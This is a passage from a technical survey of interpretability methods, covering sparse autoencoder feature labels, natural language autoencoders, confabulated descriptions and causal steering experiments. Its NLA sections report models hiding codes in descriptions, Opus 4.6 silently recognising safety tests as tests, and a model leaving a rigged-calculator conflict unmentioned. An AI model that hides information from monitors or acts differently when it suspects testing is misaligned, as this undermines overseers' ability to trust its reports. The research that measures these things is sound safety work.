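| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |

The paper's headline figure is that 45 to 90 percent of candidates responded to the inserted tokens. This figure includes small effects and covers only the 14 main configurations. The other eight widen the range to 43 to 96 percent. Large effects occurred in 23 to 66 percent of candidates in the main configurations, but in only 1 to 8 percent in the two Gemma 2 models.

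For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, the insertions raised the candidates' mean activation from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 they reached on real reasoning text. The median rose from 26.2 to 68.5, but it was 144.2 on reasoning text. So inserted words can reproduce much, but not all, of a typical candidate's response.

A feature's label can be correct even if the feature responds strongly to a single word. The Golden Gate Bridge feature would presumably respond if someone inserted the bridge's name into a recipe, and that response would fit its label. The same test counts against the label "reasoning" because a text can contain "wait" or "therefore" without containing any reasoning.

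### Counterexamples written by a language model

From each configuration, the team took up to 20 candidate features that barely responded to inserted tokens. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, each feature's top tokens and some of the passages that activated it. Gemini proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detected, then wrote ordinary texts that fitted the hypothesis and reworded the reasoning passages while keeping their content. An ordinary text counted as a false positive if it pushed the feature above half of its highest activation on the reasoning samples. A reworded passage counted as a false negative if the feature stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and could stop once it had three false positives and three false negatives.

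One of these features, number 1123 in Gemma 3 4B, fired on a first-person solution to a problem about how many stickers Jane has left after giving away four of her seven. It did not fire when Gemini rewrote the sticker problem in impersonal prose. It fired strongly on a passage Gemini wrote about someone who "first comprehensively filtered the water supply" of a colony and then "thoroughly inspected the storage tanks". Another feature fired on instructions for wrapping plates separately before a move.

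None of the 248 features examined in the main configurations met the criteria, and Gemini rated 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. In the other configurations, 126 checks also found no genuine reasoning feature.

Some of the counterexamples are disputable. The passage about plates sets out what to do and in what order, so it is a false positive only if planning does not count as reasoning. The sticker paraphrase describes the method without narrating the steps, and a reasoning feature might reasonably track the narration. Gemini wrote the hypothesis and the texts and made the final classification, so one mistaken idea of reasoning could affect all three.

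Three successes in up to 50 attempts would also show only that counterexamples exist. In practice, they were easy to find. For three quarters of the 153 features the paper counted, two rounds or fewer were enough, so at least 3 in 10 attempts of each kind succeeded.

The researchers also tried adding the directions of three top candidates to Gemma 3 12B's activations while it answered test questions. None improved its accuracy. On a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9 percent to between 13.6 and 33.3 percent. A fall to 13.6 percent is large, although the paper describes the effects of steering as minimal changes or degradations. The drop is still weak evidence about what the feature means, because a strong enough push along almost any direction can disrupt a model.

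### Why sparsity favours a simple cue

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem that suggests why SAEs might find cues more easily than reasoning. Suppose that every passage of reasoning produces an activation with one part that is always the same, such as the response to "wait", and another that varies with the subject and phrasing:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The cue has direction $v_1$ and strength $a$. The varied part $g$ is random and spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, all at right angles to the cue and to one another. Its average squared length is 1, so $b$ sets its overall size. Now give the SAE a perfect dictionary $W$, with one feature for each direction, and let it choose the strengths $z$ that minimise

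$$\lVert h-Wz\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

Because the directions are at right angles, the SAE can solve for each one separately. The best strength is the true component moved toward zero by $\lambda/2$, or exactly zero if the component is smaller than that. The cue therefore loses $\lambda/2$ once. Each component of the varied part has a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, which shrinks as the number of directions grows. With enough directions, nearly every component is smaller than $\lambda/2$ and disappears. The theorem puts an upper limit on the squared length that survives:

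$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\right]\le b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For a worked example, set $a = b = \lambda$, so that the cue and the varied part start with the same squared length on average. The proof also contains an exact formula, which gives the last column:

| Part of the activation | Directions | $u$ | Upper limit on share kept | Exact share kept |
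|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 1 | – | – | 25% |
| Varied part, few directions | 4 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| Varied part, many directions | 64 | 4 | 0.007% | 0.0006% |

With 64 directions, almost none of the varied part remains, while the cue keeps a quarter of its squared length. A similar bound holds for SAEs that keep only the $K$ strongest features. If $K$ is 10 and the varied part has 1,000 directions, the SAE preserves at most 17 percent of the varied part's squared length.

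The result depends on the assumption that the cue is the only thing all reasoning passages share. If a model had a stable direction for reasoning itself, that direction could take the place of $v_1$, and the theorem would imply that the SAE keeps it, because the penalty favours whatever is constant, whether a word or an abstraction.

Real variation is also probably uneven across directions. Arithmetic and legal argument might each have a strong direction, and a dictionary of 16,384 features has room for both. The theorem also assumes a fixed, perfect dictionary, whereas a real SAE has to learn one. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs train.

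### Absorption

Sparsity can also cause absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire where a narrower one does. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied this using the first letter of a word, a concept that is easy to check. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 fires on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", fires there instead.

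The researchers prompted the model to name the first letter of "short" and removed features one at a time. Removing feature 1085, the "short" feature, lowered the model's preference for S far more than removing any other feature. They then repeated the test after taking out the part of feature 1085 that lay along the "starts with S" direction, which they had found with a probe, and removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature therefore supplied the information that the word starts with S.

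Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1. If the SAE keeps them as separate features, both must fire on "short", and the penalty is $1+1=2$ before multiplying by $\lambda$. If the "short" feature's direction also includes the S direction, that feature alone can reconstruct the activation. The combined direction has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty falls to about 1.41 with no loss of accuracy. This is possible because "short" always starts with S. In an experiment with four artificial features, an SAE recovered all four when they fired independently. When one could fire only if another did, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one.

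Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. They probably undercounted it because they included only cases where the main feature was completely inactive and a single other feature had by far the largest effect. They distinguish absorption from ordinary splitting, such as when one SAE had separate features for words starting with lower-case "l" and capital "L". Splitting is less of a problem because both features are easy to find and label.

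A "deception" feature could have the same kind of gap, firing on most lies but not on tax fraud, because a narrower tax-fraud feature has absorbed the deception direction. The top activating texts would not reveal this. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as a sign that the information is absent.

### Are the criteria too strict?

Absorption may prevent any single feature from meeting Ma and colleagues' criteria. If a narrower feature had absorbed arithmetic, a reasoning feature would fail on an arithmetic passage, even if the model still represented that passage as reasoning. Feature 6510 would fail a test that required it to fire on every word beginning with S, although "starts with S" is a useful label for it. Reasoning is a much broader concept than a first letter, and the model may spread it over many features. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this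 possibility and add that a feature might respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. Their results do not rule out either possibility.

The criteria are still a fair test of the claim that one feature stands for reasoning. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the useful rule that a test should hold constant whatever the label implies should not matter. A feature named after a word may stop firing when someone replaces the word, but a feature named "reasoning" should keep firing when someone rewrites an argument in the third person without losing the argument.

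The pass-or-fail verdict seems too strict. A feature that fires on 90 percent of careful paraphrases and one that fires on 10 percent could both fail, yet they would deserve very different labels. Reporting the percentage would be more informative.

### The same sentence in two alphabets

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) measured such proportions using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A fixed rule converts one to the other without loss, so the meaning certainly stays the same. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma 3 27B, along with paraphrases that native speakers had checked and corrected.

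The first measurement compared whole sets of features. For two texts with active features $F(s)$ and $F(s')$ at their last tokens, the overlap is

$$J=\frac{|F(s)\cap F(s')|}{|F(s)\cup F(s')|}$$

so 1 means identical sets and 0 means nothing in common. Averaged over the layers, the overlap was 0.73 when only the alphabet changed, 0.63 when only the wording changed and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian in the same alphabet. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it differ in all these ways, but their overlap was still 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. It peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Many features therefore respond to something that the two sentences share, and the most obvious candidate is their meaning.

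Karne then tested individual labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. The test used features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content, such as "political leaders". The table shows how often they failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
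|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The average miss rate for Serbian was about four times the rate for English paraphrases at layer 53, but only 1.4 times the English rate at layer 16. One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

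The comparison with English overstates the gap, because Karne chose features that had already fired on the English original. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets avoids this problem, because neither Serbian version was used to select features. At layer 53, features missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one (95 percent interval 1.23 to 1.48). However, a "miss" means only that the feature was inactive at the last token, and it may have fired earlier in the sentence.

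The features thus generalise beyond one language's wording, but not to every wording of the concept. Karne's explanation is that features are more reliable on forms of language common in training data. In Common Crawl, a large web archive, English is the main language of 40 to 45 percent of recent pages, and Serbian of less than 0.3 percent. This difference fits the explanation, but Karne did not examine Gemma's own training data. When a feature fails to fire, another may also fire in its place, in which case the model has not lost the content.

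### Revising the label

Counterexamples can also help researchers write better labels. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) argues that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to overlook features with several meanings. The paper tests labels on close negative sentences, which resemble the activating sentences but do not make the feature fire. For example, the label "positions in team sports" is too broad for the feature for tight ends in American football. A sentence about a baseball shortstop would expose the error, because the label wrongly predicts that the feature will fire. An unrelated sentence, such as one about months in *The Lord of the Rings*, would not.

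Their method revises a description over several rounds and can list separate components for a feature that responds to more than one thing. They report that this improved the labels, and that testing on close negatives revealed biases in existing labeling methods.

The forum post *Automating interpretability with agents* checked 50 labels from Delphi, an automatic labeling pipeline, and judged 19 inadequate. Seven were not sensitive enough, seven failed to identify features better described by their effect on the output, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. According to the post, labels end up too narrow or too broad partly because automatic pipelines lack negative cases and adversarial texts.

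A revised label needs new counterexamples, because someone could keep adding exceptions until the label fits every text already tried. After Gemini's tests, the description of feature 1123 changed from "reasoning" to first-person accounts of a process that contain sequence words such as "first" and adverbs such as "thoroughly". The new description correctly covers the water-supply text, which "reasoning" did not. A tester can now try to break it with a first-person account that leaves out the adverbs.

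## Rebuilding an activation from its description

The tests so far have measured whether a label predicts which texts make a feature fire. Researchers can also test a description by hiding the activation and measuring how much of it someone can rebuild from the description alone. In May 2026, Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a system that automates this test. It describes a model's whole activation at one token rather than a single feature, and nobody has to know the right description in advance.

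### Two copies of the model

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the slot where it would normally receive a token, and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those passages and guesses the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the guess and the original:

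$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ is a description sampled from the verbalizer $V$, and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's guess. The team compares this error with $\mathcal{L}_0$, the error from guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$ every time. The resulting score is called the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

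$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathcal{L}_0}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_0=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2$$

A reconstruction with an FVE of 0 is no better than the constant guess, and one with an FVE of 1 matches the activation exactly. At 0.7, the remaining error is 30 percent of $\mathcal{L}_0$.

The reconstructor learns to predict activations from their descriptions, using ordinary regression. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of description that led to small reconstruction errors.

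Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because the model has never received its later-layer activations as input. The team therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each of a set of text snippets, then trained both copies on these summaries, paired with the activations from the same snippets. This warm start gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models. The verbalizer's initial vocabulary came from another model's guesses about text, made without access to any activations.

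### Why a false description can score well

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the objective does not require a description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. The warm start helps keep the text readable, as does a penalty that grows as the verbalizer's word choices move away from those it learned in the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

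The verbalizer and reconstructor could also learn to hide a code in readable text. To check, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor did not rely much on exact wording or order.

These checks would miss a code made of false statements, because a paraphrase or translation keeps the false statement. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found such codes in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on some false wording. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent, while true statements kept their effect. The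 false wording was therefore a private convention between the two models trained together. Whether full-sized NLAs develop such conventions is unknown.

A description can also score well by copying the input. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of the original text. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that described 12 activations in a row. Descriptions from Anthropic's NLAs sometimes quote the input, but they can't copy all of it, because they are under 500 tokens and Anthropic also trained on longer passages.

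The objective can also fail to reward true information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) show this in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. Let $\mu(z)$ be the average of all the activations that could have produced the description $z$. Since activations and guesses both have length 1, the lowest expected error that any reconstructor can reach is

$$2-2\,\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

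Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A true description that rules out north and south leaves east and west, which average to zero, as all four directions do. The lowest expected error is 2 with or without this information, so the verbalizer cannot reduce the error by including it.

### False claims in the descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain invented details, which researchers call confabulations. In one example from Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the description of an activation from a rhyming couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text.

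Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the original text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about specifics. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, a description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Even the false claims were usually related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

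The team then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences are too noisy to identify which claims in a given description are false.

If true claims help the score more, training should gradually remove false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found instead that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues found something worse when they retrained NLAs on three open models. As the FVE rose, so did an index that combined unsupported claims with writing defects, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. They also tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge model read each description and tried to pick the true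 continuation of the text from ten candidates, and another judge call checked the description's claims against the text:

| Model described | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

Most of the claims in a description can evidently be unsupported while the description still contains enough to recognise the text. "Unsupported" is broad and covers any claim that the text does not state or imply. The two teams also used different models and judges, so the flat and rising trends may both be real.

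Dingeto's work suggests why false details remain in the descriptions. In descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B, Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives. Only about 2 percent of the changes had a detectable effect on the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed content known to be in the activation. But paraphrasing the descriptions also did little harm to the reconstruction, while masking their content words made it much worse, so the reconstruction score seems to depend mainly on the gist.

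When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims directly throughout training, the verbalizer's descriptions became vague. Its description of a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell began "Academic event or presentation announcement". A short period of supervision at the end of training improved accuracy with much less loss of detail. Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task instead. Their reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has to remove the noise, which rewards descriptions that rule out wrong candidates. The share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted fell from 78–84 percent to 61–73 percent, and the descriptions remained about as useful for prediction.

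### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the content of a description affects what the model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model tends to follow with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the line break after it mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had chosen the rhyme before writing the second line.

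The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}})-R(z_{\text{original}})$$

They then added this difference to the model's real activation at the line break, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

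At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the team replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited description, the rhyme did not change in Opus 4.6, but it consistently became "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the team made the replacement at a layer where earlier work had located rhyme planning.

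A direction built from text about mice might make the word "mouse" more likely whether or not the model had planned anything. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the system prompt and steered with the difference. This made the model give odd numbers more often, and by more than a random direction did. The edit mentioned no particular number, so it can't have worked by promoting a word. The original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

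### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows only that a description picks out the right activation. In its example, a description has two parts: a list of words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and a claim that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The list identifies the state and may be enough to reconstruct the activation. The claim explains what the state does. If someone replaced it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector, regardless of whether either claim was true.

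Sviatoslav Chalnev had earlier developed a similar method independently, and its descriptions picked the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle worked, "not that the descriptions are good". Linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

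Šekrst and Geld read the deletion experiment in the same way. False but relevant claims help the reconstruction because they point to roughly the right region of activation space, and true claims help more because they are usually closer. The deleted claims were all about the input text, so the experiment did not test any claim about what the model was doing. They accept that the edited states affected the output, but the reward edit does not show that the state was a belief about rewards, since a representation of the instructions could respond in the same way.

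Bazzani and Mossing came closer to testing an explanation. They showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model answered the last question wrongly, they removed the mark to see whether it had caused the mistake. A judge then had to work out the cause from the NLA's description. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of the team's changes to the method helped. The activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark. If so, better training would not produce a reliable explanation.

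Anthropic responds to this kind of worry by recommending that people read descriptions for themes and confirm them by independent methods. In one case, a rigged calculator gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand. An attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features contribute to an output, supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. In another case, descriptions led the team to faulty training data that had made a model switch languages.

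Independent checks are harder when the claim is about what the model believes. NLA descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised some safety tests as tests without writing that it did. These descriptions were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and became more or less common when the team steered the model toward or away from awareness of testing. Making the prompts more realistic tended to make the descriptions rarer. Šekrst and Geld argue that a state tracking artificial-sounding prompts could show the same pattern. The checks do not rule out this explanation, which raises the same problem as the earlier example of "wait" and "reasoning".

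As a remedy, they propose using the mouse edit routinely. If editing a clause of the explanation does not change the reconstruction, the score is not evidence for that clause. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether it behaves as the clause predicts.

### Labels written from a feature's direction

A verbalizer turns vectors into text, so it can also be given the direction of a single SAE feature. Lin and Chanin (2026) tried this on Neuronpedia with Anthropic's NLA for Gemma 3 27B, and reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that some of the labels were passable. They wrote that they had "no idea why this (sometimes) works". The verbalizer was trained on whole activations, which combine many features, so a single direction is a very different input.

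Lin and Chanin also gave existing labels to the reconstructor and compared its output with each feature's direction. The match was almost always very poor. They suspect the method is flawed, because it compares the whole activations that the reconstructor produces with isolated directions. A low score of this kind is therefore not evidence against a label.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a model specifically for this task. They added a feature's direction to the activations of a Gemma 3 model partway through its layers, then trained the later layers to write that feature's Neuronpedia label. A judge model compared the results for new features with their Neuronpedia labels. These are the agreement rates for the best configuration, in the 27-billion-parameter model:

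| Training examples | Features with acceptable Neuronpedia labels | Features with the best labels | Best labels, start of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

The last column covers features that this SAE's training method prioritises. Agreement was lower in later layers and smaller models. The test excluded features whose Neuronpedia labels had failed a quality filter.

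The trained model was tested on features it had never seen, so it is not just recalling labels. When the researchers combined the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts", the model wrote "love of coffee". *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also reports that fine-tuned models describe features better than a method that relies on the most similar labeled features. The descriptions were better when the model writing them resembled the model under study, so familiarity with a similar activation space may partly explain the result.

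But agreement with Neuronpedia does not show that a label is correct. Neuronpedia's labels come from each feature's top activating texts, the same kind of evidence that led to three different meanings for neuron 221. A model trained to reproduce those labels can learn their mistakes. A label that differs from Neuronpedia's can even be more accurate. Neuronpedia labeled one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model wrote "forever", the word on which the feature consistently fired most strongly.

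These labels also describe only part of a feature, since a feature's direction does not determine when it fires. For example, the "short" feature had absorbed "starts with S", so a label written from its direction might mention the letter S, even though the feature does not fire on most words that start with S.

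## Changing a feature and watching the output

A feature can fire reliably on a concept but have no effect on what the model writes. To measure its effect, researchers change the feature's strength while the model runs and compare the output with that of a normal run.

### Three kinds of edit

Let $z_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction. Ablation sets $z_i$ to zero, as if the feature had not fired. Steering sets it to a chosen value $c$, often well above its usual range. Swapping sets $z_i$ in the model's run on input B to the value it had in the run on input A.

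| Edit | New strength | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | $0$ | $h - z_i d_i$ |
| Steering | $c$ | $h + (c - z_i)\,d_i$ |
| Swapping A into B | $z_i^A$ | $h_B + (z_i^A - z_i^B)\,d_i$ |

These formulas change the feature and leave the rest of the activation alone. That takes some care with an SAE, because an SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly. If $e$ is the part it misses and $D$ is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, the real activation is $h = b + Dz + e$. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that keeps the missing part:

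$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z'-z)$$

The simpler method is to replace the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, $b + Dz'$. This also deletes $e$, so the measured effect combines the feature edit with the loss of $e$. Suppose the activation is (3, 4), the SAE reconstructs it as (3, 3), and one feature supplies the first number. Ablating that feature should give (0, 4), but replacing the whole activation gives (0, 3), which also changes the second number. Whole replacement can alter the output even when no feature is edited ($z' = z$), whereas the formula above returns the original activation.

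Replacing a model's activations with their reconstructions harms its predictions more in some models and layers than in others. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) measured the resulting change in prediction loss. In Llama 3 8B, replacement increased the loss less in later layers, partly because the rest of the model amplified the error less. In GPT-2 Small, the effect varied much less between layers.

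Even a clean edit needs a control, since removing any active feature may do some harm. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) ablated sets of features linked to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, while preserving the reconstruction error. For comparison, it used 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their features fired. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and architecture, by more than expected from removing similarly active features.

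A large effect is not enough to show that a feature is meaningful. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that choosing features by the size of their ablation effect often selects features that mainly reconstruct the single direction in which activations vary most. Those features also tend to depend on the SAE's random seed.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first identifying the state as Texas, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the intermediate step, Texas.

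They started with a more readable substitute for the model, a transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder is related to an SAE, but it learns to reproduce what some of the model's layers compute instead of rebuilding a single activation. The team traced how the features influenced one another on the Dallas prompt and sorted the important ones into groups with labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The resulting graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a shortcut that skipped Texas.

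The graph describes the substitute model, so the team tested it on the real one. They pushed each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal strength, which is a stronger edit than ablation. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" instead weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" almost unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model output something other than a capital.

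In the most informative experiment, the team ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of "California" features. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

Few explanations other than the label "California" predict the answer "Sacramento". If the edit had merely disrupted the model, so that it named one of the other 49 state capitals at random, it would have said "Sacramento" about 2 percent of the time. A disrupted model might favour large states, so the real figure is probably higher, but still far below what the label predicts. A steering experiment that makes text "sound more deceptive" could be much weaker evidence. If a judge would say the same of about half of all random edits, the result could favour the label by a factor of two at most. A researcher can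 also find a change of tone after the fact, whereas Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels before they measured any effects.

The swap does not rule out that the "California" features simply promote words associated with California, such as "Sacramento". The suppression of "say a capital" makes this less likely, because it shows that the answer also depends on the request for a capital. A further test would insert the same features into a prompt about a state's largest city. If the "California" label is correct, the model should answer "Los Angeles".

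Lindsey and colleagues also inserted places that are not US states. Some of these swaps needed a stronger intervention, which they took as a sign that the features fitted less naturally into the computation. They chose this case because it succeeded, and estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because their method fixes activations before a chosen layer at values that follow from the graph. They therefore put most weight on the model's output.

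Šekrst and Geld accept the Dallas case as the best available standard for an explanation. The changed features belong to the transcoder, but the production model gave the answer. If the transcoder were misleading, the effects it predicts would tend not to appear.

### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

Few labels have been tested this specifically. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues made an early attempt to do so on a large scale, using GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons. If a neuron stands for years, copying its value from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001.

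The labels had already predicted firing poorly. For 300 of the highest-scoring labels, neurons fired on 64 percent of the test phrases that fitted the label, and only 50 percent of the phrases that made them fire fitted it. For the swaps, the team chose a few common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and places, and edited neurons in groups. On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because they fired on the relevant words changed it far more often. The team found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, so the neuron may have been too small a unit for any label to pass this test.

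In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) identified another reason why labels fail such tests. A label written from the texts that activate a feature describes its input, and its effect on the output can be quite different. One of their features fired mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, so its input alone would have led to the label "business competition", but amplifying it made the model write about war. This makes sense because the feature promotes "war" in contexts that call for phrases such as "trade war" or "bidding war".

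They compared three sources of labels. One was the usual set of top activating texts. Another was a list of the tokens that the feature's direction promotes most, which they calculated without running the model on any text:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and LayerNorm is the rescaling just before it. The last source was a list of the tokens whose logits changed most when the team amplified the feature on 32 random snippets of text.

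To test a label, the researchers gave the model neutral openings such as "I think" and amplified the feature while it wrote. They did the same with two random features, adjusting the strengths so that all three disturbed the model's predictions equally. A judge model then read the label and picked which of the three sets of texts matched it, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The test included SAE features in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. For these features, the judge was right for 49.2 percent of labels from activating texts, 56.5 percent of those from the calculated list and 54.9 percent of those from the measured list. Combining the sources raised the success rate to about 66 percent at best.

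The ranking of the labels reversed when the team tested whether they predicted when a feature would fire. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, labels based on activating texts passed 85.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.2 and 74 percent for the two kinds based on outputs.

The team also read the input and output labels of 100 SAE features, considering only labels that had passed the tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output label was more general. For another 23, the labels described different aspects that combined into a fuller meaning, and for the remaining 13 they had no clear relation. The mismatch is probably greater among features as a whole, because this sample left out labels that failed the tests.

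Output labels can also help find inputs that activate a feature. The team wrote prompts for 1,850 features that had never fired in a public dataset, using the tokens those features promoted. The prompts activated 62 percent of the residual-stream features in this group, though most of the successes came from a single token after the start-of-text marker.

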